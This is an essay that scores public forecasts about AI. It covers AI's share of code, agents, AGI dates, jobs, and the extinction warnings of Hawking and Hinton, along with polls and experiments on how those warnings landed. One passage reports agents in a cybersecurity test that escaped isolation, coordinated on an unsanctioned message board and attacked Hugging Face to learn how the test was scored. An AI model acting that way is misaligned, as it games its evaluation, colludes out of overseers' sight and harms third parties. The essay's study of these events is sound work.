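Schmidt's forecast was on time, taking about 0.6 of the time allowed if the deadline was two years and the count runs from July 2025 to October 2026. Few human mathematicians have settled anything as famous as the Jacobian conjecture, though a strict judge might object that a world-class mathematician also invents theories and chooses good problems. Schmidt was passing on the views of people in San Francisco, who deserve part of the credit. His other forecasts from that month are still open. Fortune (2025) quotes him predicting "specialized AI savants in every field within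 five years", and on the podcast he expected superintelligence within ten years.

The verdict on Marcus is "too cautious". Many others were cautious too. Most AI researchers in surveys expected such results decades later, and Todd, who is more bullish than most, gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. But Marcus went further, calling the forecast a fantasy rather than just unlikely.

Marcus's mistake probably had the same source as LeCun's "doomed" argument. Both men saw that language models make many errors and inferred that they couldn't do work in which a single error is fatal. But in mathematics, a model can fail on most attempts and still solve a problem if a checker can recognise a correct proof. If one attempt in 1,000 produces a correct proof, 5,000 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one. The same model would be useless to someone who needed the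 right answer the first time and couldn't check it.

The proofs also count against LeCun's claim on the Big Technology Podcast, as reported in a summary, that language models are limited to regurgitation and retrieval. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models can't have retrieved them. LeCun also argued there that scientific discovery requires asking new questions and that language models can't do this. The results of 2026 hardly test this second claim, because people had posed the famous problems long ago.

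### Bets that run to the end of 2027

At the end of 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on how many of ten tasks AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Ordinary people can do some of the tasks, but only exceptional people can do the others. Marcus said that no system had solved more than four by the end of 2025, and perhaps none had solved any. The bet still has a year to run.

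Marcus has had less success getting Musk to bet. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says he offered to bet a million dollars against Musk's 2024 forecast and got no answer. In August 2026 Musk predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level, apart from work that requires shaping atoms. Marcus offered to bet another million, and Musk again didn't reply.

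## Company leaders on coding, jobs and AGI

Marcus and LeCun judge language models mostly from the outside, but other prominent forecasters lead companies that build them. Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. All four leaders can see what their companies' models do months before the public can, and they gain when people believe that AI will soon be very powerful.

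### 90% of which code?

Amodei made his best-known short-range forecast on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He expected programmers to become more productive at first, because people would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, but he thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too.

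He didn't say whose code he meant, but the plainest reading is all the code that programmers write for a living. Soon after the six months ended, The Information asked Claude to check that version of the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code, but only 20 to 25% of the code that went into production.

A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but later surveys support it. In early 2026, developers at more than 500 organisations told the research firm DX that AI wrote about 30% of their merged code, meaning code accepted into a team's shared codebase. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) takes its higher figure from a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. The true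 share could differ substantially from any of these figures, but it is very unlikely to have been 90% in September 2025.

The forecast is more accurate if it was only about Anthropic. In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's head, that it was "absolutely true" there and at several companies Anthropic worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the most careful check, draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimates that Claude wrote around 50% of the code merged that month. The share was probably closer to 90% counting all code that was at all useful, including scripts that people run once and throw away.

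The share of code written by AI has kept rising. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, gives a figure of 70 to 90% for Anthropic as a whole in January 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May. The real figure may have been higher, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's work and the code not credited to Claude includes files that no person wrote. OpenAI's president put its share at roughly 80% that spring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). Google reported in April that AI wrote 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. More than a year after Amodei spoke, all three companies' figures for merged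 or new code were still below 90%.

| Which code | Autumn 2025 | 2026 | Verdict | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professional code | 20–25% | 30–47% | Not met | above 3.5 |
| Merged code at Anthropic | about 50% | over 80% (May) | Late at best | above 2.3, or slightly less if the tracking gaps are large |
| All useful code at Anthropic, with scripts | nearer 90% than 50% | 90% or more | On time or slightly late | about 1 |

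Redwood Research interprets "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance within six months. On either of the first two readings, that gives a Brier score of 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Missing by several months is a small error compared with Simon's 30 years on chess, but Amodei was forecasting only the next half-year, on a subject where he could have asked his own staff for the numbers. He also later said the forecast had come true, though by the usual measure it hadn't.

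His twelve-month forecast said only that AI "may" write essentially all code, so it can't be scored. It came true for some people. Nolan reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, had written no code himself for more than two months by January 2026.

### How AI can write most of the code and save little work

Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines of code a week by hand, then gets an AI system that adds 9,000 more, mostly for charts and small tools that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI now writes 90% of the team's code. If each new line is worth a tenth as much as an old one, the team's total output is worth only 1.9 times as much as before.

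METR (2026) lists this as one possible reason that Anthropic's code output overstates its progress, and suggests that such code might be 5 to 20% as valuable as normal code. In the example, that range gives a gain of 1.45 to 2.8 times. AI may also use more lines than a person for the same job.

Anthropic reports a much larger increase in code output than in the overall speed of research and development. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI made them about four times as productive, which Anthropic thinks is also somewhat high. METR notes that a company report on its Mythos model puts the overall speed-up of research and development "well short of" two times. Engineers also have to review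 code, choose experiments and wait for computers to run them, and writing code faster doesn't help much with those tasks.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes Amodei as saying that when AI writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", or perhaps more, because each can get more done. So he was not predicting that programmers would lose their jobs within six months, though many people understood his coding forecast that way.

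In January 2026 he made a bolder forecast, that models might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work in six to twelve months. The twelve months end in a few weeks. In September, the company's own figure for the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads was still about a quarter, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). That figure covers research as well as engineering, but it makes the forecast look unlikely to come true by January.

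### Altman's agents

Altman wrote in *Reflections* in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and that they might "materially change the output of companies". An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program.

A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that agents had become impressive at programming but that nothing comparable had appeared for other jobs. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes unsuccessfully trying to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website.

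Newport was right about most office work, but his timing was unlucky. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes how programmers' opinions of AI agents had reversed a few weeks earlier, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had dismissed agents as "slop" in October 2025, but by December he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Developers' output then rose from about one billion changes saved to the code-hosting site GitHub in all of 2025 to 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

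Because Altman wrote "may", nobody can strictly prove him wrong. If he meant it as a forecast, the first half was on time for programming and the second half was a few months late. For most other jobs, the forecast still looks premature. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that the testing company Andon Labs put under an AI manager. The manager hired two baristas and arranged an electricity supplier, but it also ordered 120 eggs, though the kitchen had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. On tests of short, clearly defined office tasks, however, AI graders now rate the best model's answer above a professional's more than 95% of the time. The café's results are more relevant to an employer who wants a worker to operate unsupervised.

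### Smarter than any human by the end of 2025

Musk gave several versions of his forecast within a few weeks. FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* quotes a March 2024 post in which he wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". He was replying to Kurzweil's date of 2029, which he thought was far too late. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes an April interview in which his "guess" was "around the end of next year". Musk had previously expected full AGI by 2029.

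In the same interview he defined AGI as AI that is "smarter than the smartest human" and said it would come "next year, within two years", according to HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla’s Musk* (2024). The two-year deadline falls in April 2026.

"Smarter" is too vague a word for a forecast, since a 2024 chatbot could already recall more facts than any person. The annual review *2025 in AI predictions* calls Musk's forecast "mostly false" and notes that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to judge. "Mostly false" seems right for the end of 2025, when the best models still failed at tasks that an ordinary office worker does every day. A year later, models prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, but they still can't run a small café. Being smarter than any human ought to include both, so the verdict is "not met", with a ratio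 above 1.5.

In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". The forecast for 2026 will very likely be wrong, which would give it the worst possible Brier score. He has since moved the date to the end of 2027, much as he moved the deadlines for his cars.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios, for the article *Behind the Curtain*, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) wrongly dates this forecast to November 2025 and lists it as a prediction of a "white-collar bloodbath", a phrase that comes from Axios's headline.

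The forecast's range is May 2026 to May 2030, so the verdict is "open". It will be hard to score even after that, because Amodei said "could" and was urging governments to prepare. If they acted and the jobs survived, he might reasonably take some credit.

Overall American unemployment is so far well below the range he forecast. It was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Even the bottom of his range would mean roughly ten million more people out of work.

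Studies disagree about whether AI has begun to reduce young people's employment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada saw no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Young Canadians had also found it harder to get jobs that have little to do with AI.

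The researchers disagree partly because they counted different things. If a firm stops recruiting graduates but keeps its staff, the change will show up at once in hiring data but only slowly in headcount. The Canadian result is a reason for caution about blaming AI, because a weak economy hits young applicants first, whether or not employers use AI. A gap between jobs that are exposed to AI and jobs that aren't is harder to explain by a weak economy. But many exposed jobs are in technology companies, which hired too many people during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates.

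The American study is the most favourable to Amodei, but its 19% gap covers only one age group in the most exposed occupations, while his forecast was about half of the entry-level jobs in all office work. However, most of these data come from before agents became good at anything except programming, and his forecast has more than three years left to run.

### Fewer computer science students

Students may be reacting to forecasts about jobs before the evidence is available. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at American universities fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026), which uses data from the National Student Clearinghouse. Over two years, undergraduate enrolment in the subject fell by 18% and graduate enrolment by 27%. Until recently, it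 was one of the fastest-growing fields.

The enrolment figures don't record why anyone chose another subject, so they can't show whether forecasts like Amodei's contributed to the fall, though press coverage links it to AI. The two undergraduate numbers imply a fall of about 7% in the first year and 12% in the second. The larger fall came after coding agents took off, when applicants could see for themselves what the software did and hear from older friends who couldn't find work. Many graduate students in computing come from abroad, so visa rules probably explain some of the 27%.

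Amodei also warned about office work in general, yet total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. If students had simply believed him, they should also have become warier of other degrees that lead to office jobs. They seem to have reacted mainly to programming, where the change was already visible. Forecasts may well have strengthened that reaction, though only a survey that asked students for their reasons could show by how much. But students may report fear without acting on it, as seems to have happened with radiology.

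### AGI dates still ahead

The deadlines for the leaders' biggest forecasts haven't passed. *2025 in AI predictions* collects most of these forecasts, and Amodei made his in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations.

| Speaker | Made | What the AI must do | Date | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2025 | Be smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | "for sure" |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Match Nobel prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as people do, and work alone for up to weeks | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "we expect" |
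| Amodei | March 2025 | Match Nobel prize winners in many fields and do any job that people do remotely | 2027 to 2029 | 70–80% |
| Altman | 2025 | Be "AGI", with no definition given | January 2029 | "probably" |
| Musk | March 2024 | Be smarter than all humans combined | 2029 | "probably" |
| Hassabis | 2025 | Invent scientific hypotheses, such as relativity from what Einstein knew | 2028 to 2030 | "probably" |

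These leaders could look at the same AI system and disagree about whether it was AGI. Hassabis's standard requires AI to come up with new conjectures as well as prove existing ones, so the famous proofs of 2026 don't meet it. Amodei's standard doesn't require a new Einstein, but it covers every kind of remote work, including managing a café through a messaging app. An AI system might meet either standard years before the other.

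Altman's forecast is the vaguest. In *Reflections* he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but he didn't explain what that understanding was. Anthropic's forecast is the most useful, because it lists abilities that people can check and its deadline is only months away.

### Inside knowledge or salesmanship?

These forecasts may reflect information that people outside the companies lack. Company leaders' staff work with models before anyone else does, and they can see which training methods are working. Todd found that the leaders' recent forecasts were only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups had expected too little progress.

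The companies have sometimes been too cautious as well. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones from 2028, but an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. Such caution is hard to explain as advertising, because a company that cared only about impressing investors would presumably have promised more.

An insider's accurate forecast doesn't prove that inside information helped. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, said in 2025 that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. This came true early, as Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks about half the time by spring 2026. Anyone could have made the same forecast by extending METR's public graph of the length of tasks AI can complete.

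The case that leaders' forecasts are salesmanship is strongest for Musk. When he made his April 2024 forecast, he was seeking billions from investors for xAI at a valuation of up to $18 billion, according to Morris. That October, he was raising billions more when he told a Saudi investment summit that AI would be able to do anything a human can within a year or two, according to Fortune (2024). This doesn't show that he was insincere. He has been just as optimistic about cars for a decade. People who expect AI to change everything soon are also more likely to start AI companies, so founders' forecasts could be sincere and still be too early on average.

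Amodei's record is more mixed. A Redwood Research author points out that he has an incentive to make AI progress look fast and his old forecasts look right. The author is more worried by Amodei's reluctance to admit the miss than by the miss itself, because Anthropic also asks the public to trust what it says about the dangers of its models. Warning that a product may cause mass unemployment is an unusual way to sell it, though it also signals to employers that the product can replace staff.

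Internal budgets and hiring plans would help to separate the two readings, because they would show whether leaders act on the dates they give in public. If a company tells investors that AI will do all its engineering within a year while signing long contracts for new engineers, the forecast is probably for show. Comparing a leader's speeches with the company's technical reports is easier, and Anthropic does poorly on that test. Its chief executive, on stage, called a claim about AI's share of code "absolutely true" when the real share was probably near half, while its technical report made only modest claims about how much research had sped up. Redwood Research trusts the reports more because more people check them before publication.

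Inside knowledge should also help most with short forecasts about a leader's own company. Insiders and outsiders could test this by answering the same questions every six months, such as what share of merged code AI will write or how long a task it will finish unaided. The Redwood Research article's author had expected Amodei's coding forecast to fail, and he was right without running the company. This is only one case, but Amodei should have had his biggest advantage in a forecast of this kind.

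## Extinction warnings from Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton

Most of the dates that company leaders have predicted for AGI are only a few years away. Warnings that AI could end humanity have either no date or one that is decades away, so nobody can judge their accuracy yet. They are still among the most widely reported statements scientists have made about AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known early warning in 2014. Since leaving Google in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton has been the most prominent scientist giving such warnings.

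### Hawking's answer to the BBC

Hawking had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. In December 2014 the BBC asked him about his new typing software, which learned his habits and suggested the next word. He answered that the development of "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

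Hawking's warning applied only to "full" AI, meaning a machine that could match or surpass people. He said the primitive forms that already existed had been very useful. He expected a full AI to "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, while people, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete. He gave no date or probability and said only that it "could" happen, so the forecast is "unscorable".

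The Associated Press story *Hawking* (2014) included the condition, but headlines generally left it out. In *Stephen Hawking*, published in the magazine Dazed, Tsjeng (2014) joked that in another hundred years Apple's assistant Siri might be harvesting people's grandchildren as fuel cells, though Hawking had not mentioned a century or fuel cells.

The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. He too expected full AI within a few decades, but he thought people would stay in charge of it "for a decently long time".

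### Hinton's departure and his probabilities

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, and said that part of him regretted his life's work. *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, from the BBC, reports that he also said it was time to retire and praised Google's conduct. TechPowerUp quotes him saying he used to think that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". That month he wrote that he now expected it in 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence. That range runs from 2028 to 2043, so this capability forecast is still unresolved.

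Hinton gave the BBC two reasons for worrying. Many copies of a digital model can learn separately and share what they learn, as if every time one person in a group of 10,000 learned something, the rest knew it too. And a system that can set its own sub-goals, or intermediate steps toward a final goal, might decide that it needs more power.

Hinton was more careful about the limits of his knowledge than he had been when making predictions about radiologists. He called himself an expert on the science, not on policy. He also opposed stopping AI development, because he expected more benefits than risks in the short term and thought China would get ahead if America stopped.

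Hinton later gave numbers, telling BBC radio in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years. RNZ's *Geoffrey Hinton* reported the same range in May 2025. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, which shows that a minority gave very high estimates. Hinton's range is above the median and includes the mean, although the survey question, unlike his forecast, had no time limit.

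### The statements of 2023 and 2025

Hinton was also the first name on a joint warning in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* asks in one sentence for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio and Bill Gates signed it, as did the company leaders Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Because the statement is so short, someone who puts the risk at 1% could agree with it as easily as someone who puts it at 50%. The long list of names is therefore weak evidence of how likely the signatories think extinction is.

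In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the second statement, which went much further than the first by calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". According to Asia Times, the conditions for lifting the ban are broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and "strong public buy-in". BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* quotes a preamble that lists "potential human extinction" alongside concerns such as economic obsolescence and loss of freedom.

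Almost 65,000 people soon signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, including eight Nobel laureates and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. When it came out, Hinton had signed it, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had not. Hinton's signature showed that his position had hardened since 2023, though the ban would still let companies develop weaker systems.

### Why three years of survival prove little

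Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% over 30 years, spread evenly. The chance of surviving the first three years is then

0.9^(3/30) ≈ 0.99.

If the risk of a catastrophe over 30 years is 20%, spread evenly, the chance of three years without one is about 98%. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore likely even if Hinton is exactly right.

Now take someone who starts out undecided, giving a 50% chance that Hinton's 10% is right and a 50% chance that there is no risk at all. After three years of survival, the probability that Hinton is right should be

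0.9895 / (0.9895 + 1) ≈ 49.7%.

After all 30 years it would still be 47%. The evidence from the early years is probably even weaker, because Hinton expects the danger to come from machines smarter than people, so most of the risk would fall later. Survival doesn't support his figure either, since it is just as compatible with a risk of 1%.

A Brier score would be of little use in judging Hinton's forecast. If humanity still exists in 2054, a 10% forecast of extinction would score 0.01 and a 20% forecast 0.04, both worse than the 0 for someone who called extinction impossible. If humanity has died out, nobody will be left to score the forecast.

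### What can be checked sooner

The warnings rest on intermediate claims that people can test long before any extinction. In a sceptical review, *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) divides the usual argument into three steps and traces them to I. J. Good's 1965 article and the philosopher Nick Bostrom: AI improves itself in an "intelligence explosion", this produces a superintelligence, and its goals turn out to be lethally different from ours.

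Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three links has a 50% chance of holding if the previous ones do. The total risk would be 12.5%, which is within Hinton's range. New evidence about the last link could change that total considerably, raising it to 20% if the link's probability rose to 80%, or lowering it to 2.5% if the probability fell to 10%. A few good experiments on how AI systems behave could therefore change a reasonable estimate far more than decades of human survival would.

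Hinton's point about sub-goals belongs to the last link, and researchers call the general idea instrumental convergence. Whatever its goal, a system will usually do better if it stays switched on and has more resources, so advanced systems with quite different goals may all seek these things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Some of the disagreement may come from experts accepting or rejecting an argument they have never considered.

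The best public evidence so far comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

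This supports Hinton's claim that AI systems can adopt harmful sub-goals that nobody gave them. It is much weaker evidence that they will seek power or try to preserve themselves, because the agents were apparently trying to get information about a test. The message board also somewhat supports his point about shared knowledge, though the agents shared what they knew by writing to each other, which people can also do.

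Hawking's claim that AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate has had less support. At Anthropic, for example, research has sped up far less than code output. If the research speed-up began to grow steeply with each new model, Hawking's claim would look much stronger.

### Did it matter that Hawking was a physicist?

Hawking was famous for his work on black holes and had no special expertise in AI. Anyone who believed his warning because he was a genius was relying on the halo effect. Carpenter was far less famous but had at least built a chatbot. Journalists seem to have noticed the difference between fame and expertise by 2023. The Associated Press's *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) observed that the concerns of insiders like Hinton were attracting more attention than those of Elon Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky or Henry Kissinger.

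People usually reply that an argument can be judged apart from its author. Hawking's argument has three premises: people will build a machine that matches them, it will improve itself faster than they can evolve, and they won't be able to compete with it. The weakest step is from these premises to extinction, since chimpanzees can't compete with people either and some still survive. Carpenter similarly said that such a machine might help people, ignore them or destroy them, and that nobody can know which.

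According to The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, Hawking had published a similar warning with other leading scientists in May 2014. One of them was Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Once Russell, Hinton and Bengio had all made versions of the argument, critics could no longer dismiss it as the view of a physicist writing outside his field.

The same test applies to the critics, who often object that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and so distracts people from the harm AI does today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this objection into premises and a conclusion and questions each step. For instance, ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry, rather than the worry causing the investment. *Big bang, low bar* objects to a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".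 It argues that the bar for taking a risk seriously should be lower when the possible damage is greater.

This reply is logically correct, but it helps newspaper readers less than it seems to. They can see that the conclusion follows from the premises, but they need technical knowledge to judge whether a machine could redesign itself. Even Hinton's expertise in how neural networks learn covers only part of the question, because the chance of extinction also depends on what governments and companies do about the technology.

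### Polls before and after the warnings

If the warnings had greatly frightened the public, polls should show a rise in concern in 2023. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It polled 20,810 adults in April 2023, just before Hinton left Google. The later figures come from YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs and YouGov (2025).

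| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern was slightly lower six months after Hinton's departure and the joint statement, and had fallen further a year later. The April figure may already have been high, because in March Musk, Bengio and others had signed a much-publicised letter asking for a pause in AI development.

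In 2016, two years after Hawking's warning, only 5% of Britons picked robots or AI as one of up to three likely causes of human extinction, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). The share was 7% in February 2022 and 17% just after the joint statement of 2023. ChatGPT came out between those last two polls, so it may also have contributed to the increase.

A rougher American survey series helps show when awareness rose. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, asks about 300 people to name three possible causes of extinction without suggesting any. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* puts the share who mentioned AI at 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The share rose only three points in the year that included Hinton's departure and the statement, which is too little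 to distinguish from chance in samples of this size. The steepest rise came in 2026, and the Observatory suspects that faster progress and a summer of news about rogue AI caused it.

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since, so the 2025 statement had no visible effect on it.

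People can also believe the warnings without doing much about them. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### Experiments with warnings

Experiments can isolate a message's effect better than polls can. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest ones, three preregistered studies conducted in 2024. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned 10,800 Americans and Britons to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing.

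The existential items raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They had no consistent effect on worry about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which stayed higher throughout. These results count against the argument that extinction warnings distract the public from immediate harms, though the experiments didn't test whether they distract politicians or funders.

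Other studies used real coverage of famous people. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, in which 500 Americans and Dutch people each saw one article or video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study had no control group, and participants who answered the same question before and after seeing frightening coverage could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

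A CNN video about Hawking was especially effective, which one reader attributed to his reputation as a genius. Another pointed out that most of the video is an interview with the author James Barrat, and that an article mainly about Hawking had unremarkable effects. In the Existential Risk Observatory's follow-up with 350 Americans in April 2023, a Fox News article about Hinton was among the least effective items, raising the average estimate by about 4 points, while an interview with Gary Marcus raised it by 9. But only 50 people saw each item, and many of those who saw the Hinton article distrusted Fox News.

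At a Harvard book talk in March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after Soares argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of this risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 percentage points among the 15 who knew little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it was not typical of the general public.

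Hearing counterarguments may cancel much of the effect. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an automated summary of a survey of about 570 people, arguments for the risk raised people's estimates of it by only 1.3% on average when shown alone. When people also saw counterarguments, more lowered their estimates than raised them. Of these studies, this is the closest to a test of expert disagreement, but it varied the arguments and not the experts. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) tested messages about scientific consensus in two preregistered experiments and found that they increased support for AI with social benefits.

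Events may persuade the public more than famous people do. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, well behind jobs and children. They also report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement. They want stronger regulation, so they had no obvious reason to play down the warnings' success.

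Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026. Liberals found warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. When the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, the message worked much better with both groups. However, they also changed other parts of the script, and they give no effect sizes.

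None of the experiments with warnings gave people the same text under different names, so they can't show how much Hawking's or Hinton's fame added to the effect. The experiments also measured opinions within minutes of the message, and the effect may have faded by the following week.

It is hard to tell from the polls how much the warnings changed public opinion, because the warnings spread just as millions of people were trying chatbots. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51% of those who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, compared with 26% of all adults. But in late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried about extinction, compared with 36% overall. Using AI may reassure people while learning about it alarms them, or optimists may use it more and worried people may read more about it. To separate these explanations, researchers would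 have to follow the same people for months, recording their AI use and which warnings they see.

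## Does scientific prestige predict accuracy?

The records of a few famous forecasters can't show whether prestige makes a forecast more reliable. Studies that score hundreds of people by the same rules give better evidence, but their definitions of "expert" vary.

When people talk about a scientist's prestige, they tend to mix up four qualities. Fame means that the public knows the scientist's name. Scientific achievement means the quality of their research, which researchers usually measure by academic rank or by how often others cite the work. Closeness means working on the technology at the time of the forecast, and practice means having made many forecasts and learned how they turned out. Hawking had fame and achievement but had never worked on AI. Hinton had both and was also close to the technology when he spoke about radiologists, but he was not close to the work of hospitals. Superforecasters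 have practice but often lack the other three qualities.

### Fame and Tetlock's 284 experts

The best-known study of experts' forecasts is Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Over almost 20 years, he collected forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and the economy. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that the basic method was to give each expert three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election, and ask how likely each was on a scale from 0 to 10.

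Accounts of the study differ on the number of forecasts. The New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof, quoted on a Marquette Law School blog, gives some 82,000. *Tetlock podcast* (2012), a blogger's summary of a talk by Tetlock, gives 28,000, and *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, gives about 29,000. The larger figure probably counts ratings, since three ratings for each of about 27,500 answers make roughly 82,000. The better count is therefore about 28,000 forecasts, or roughly 100 per expert.

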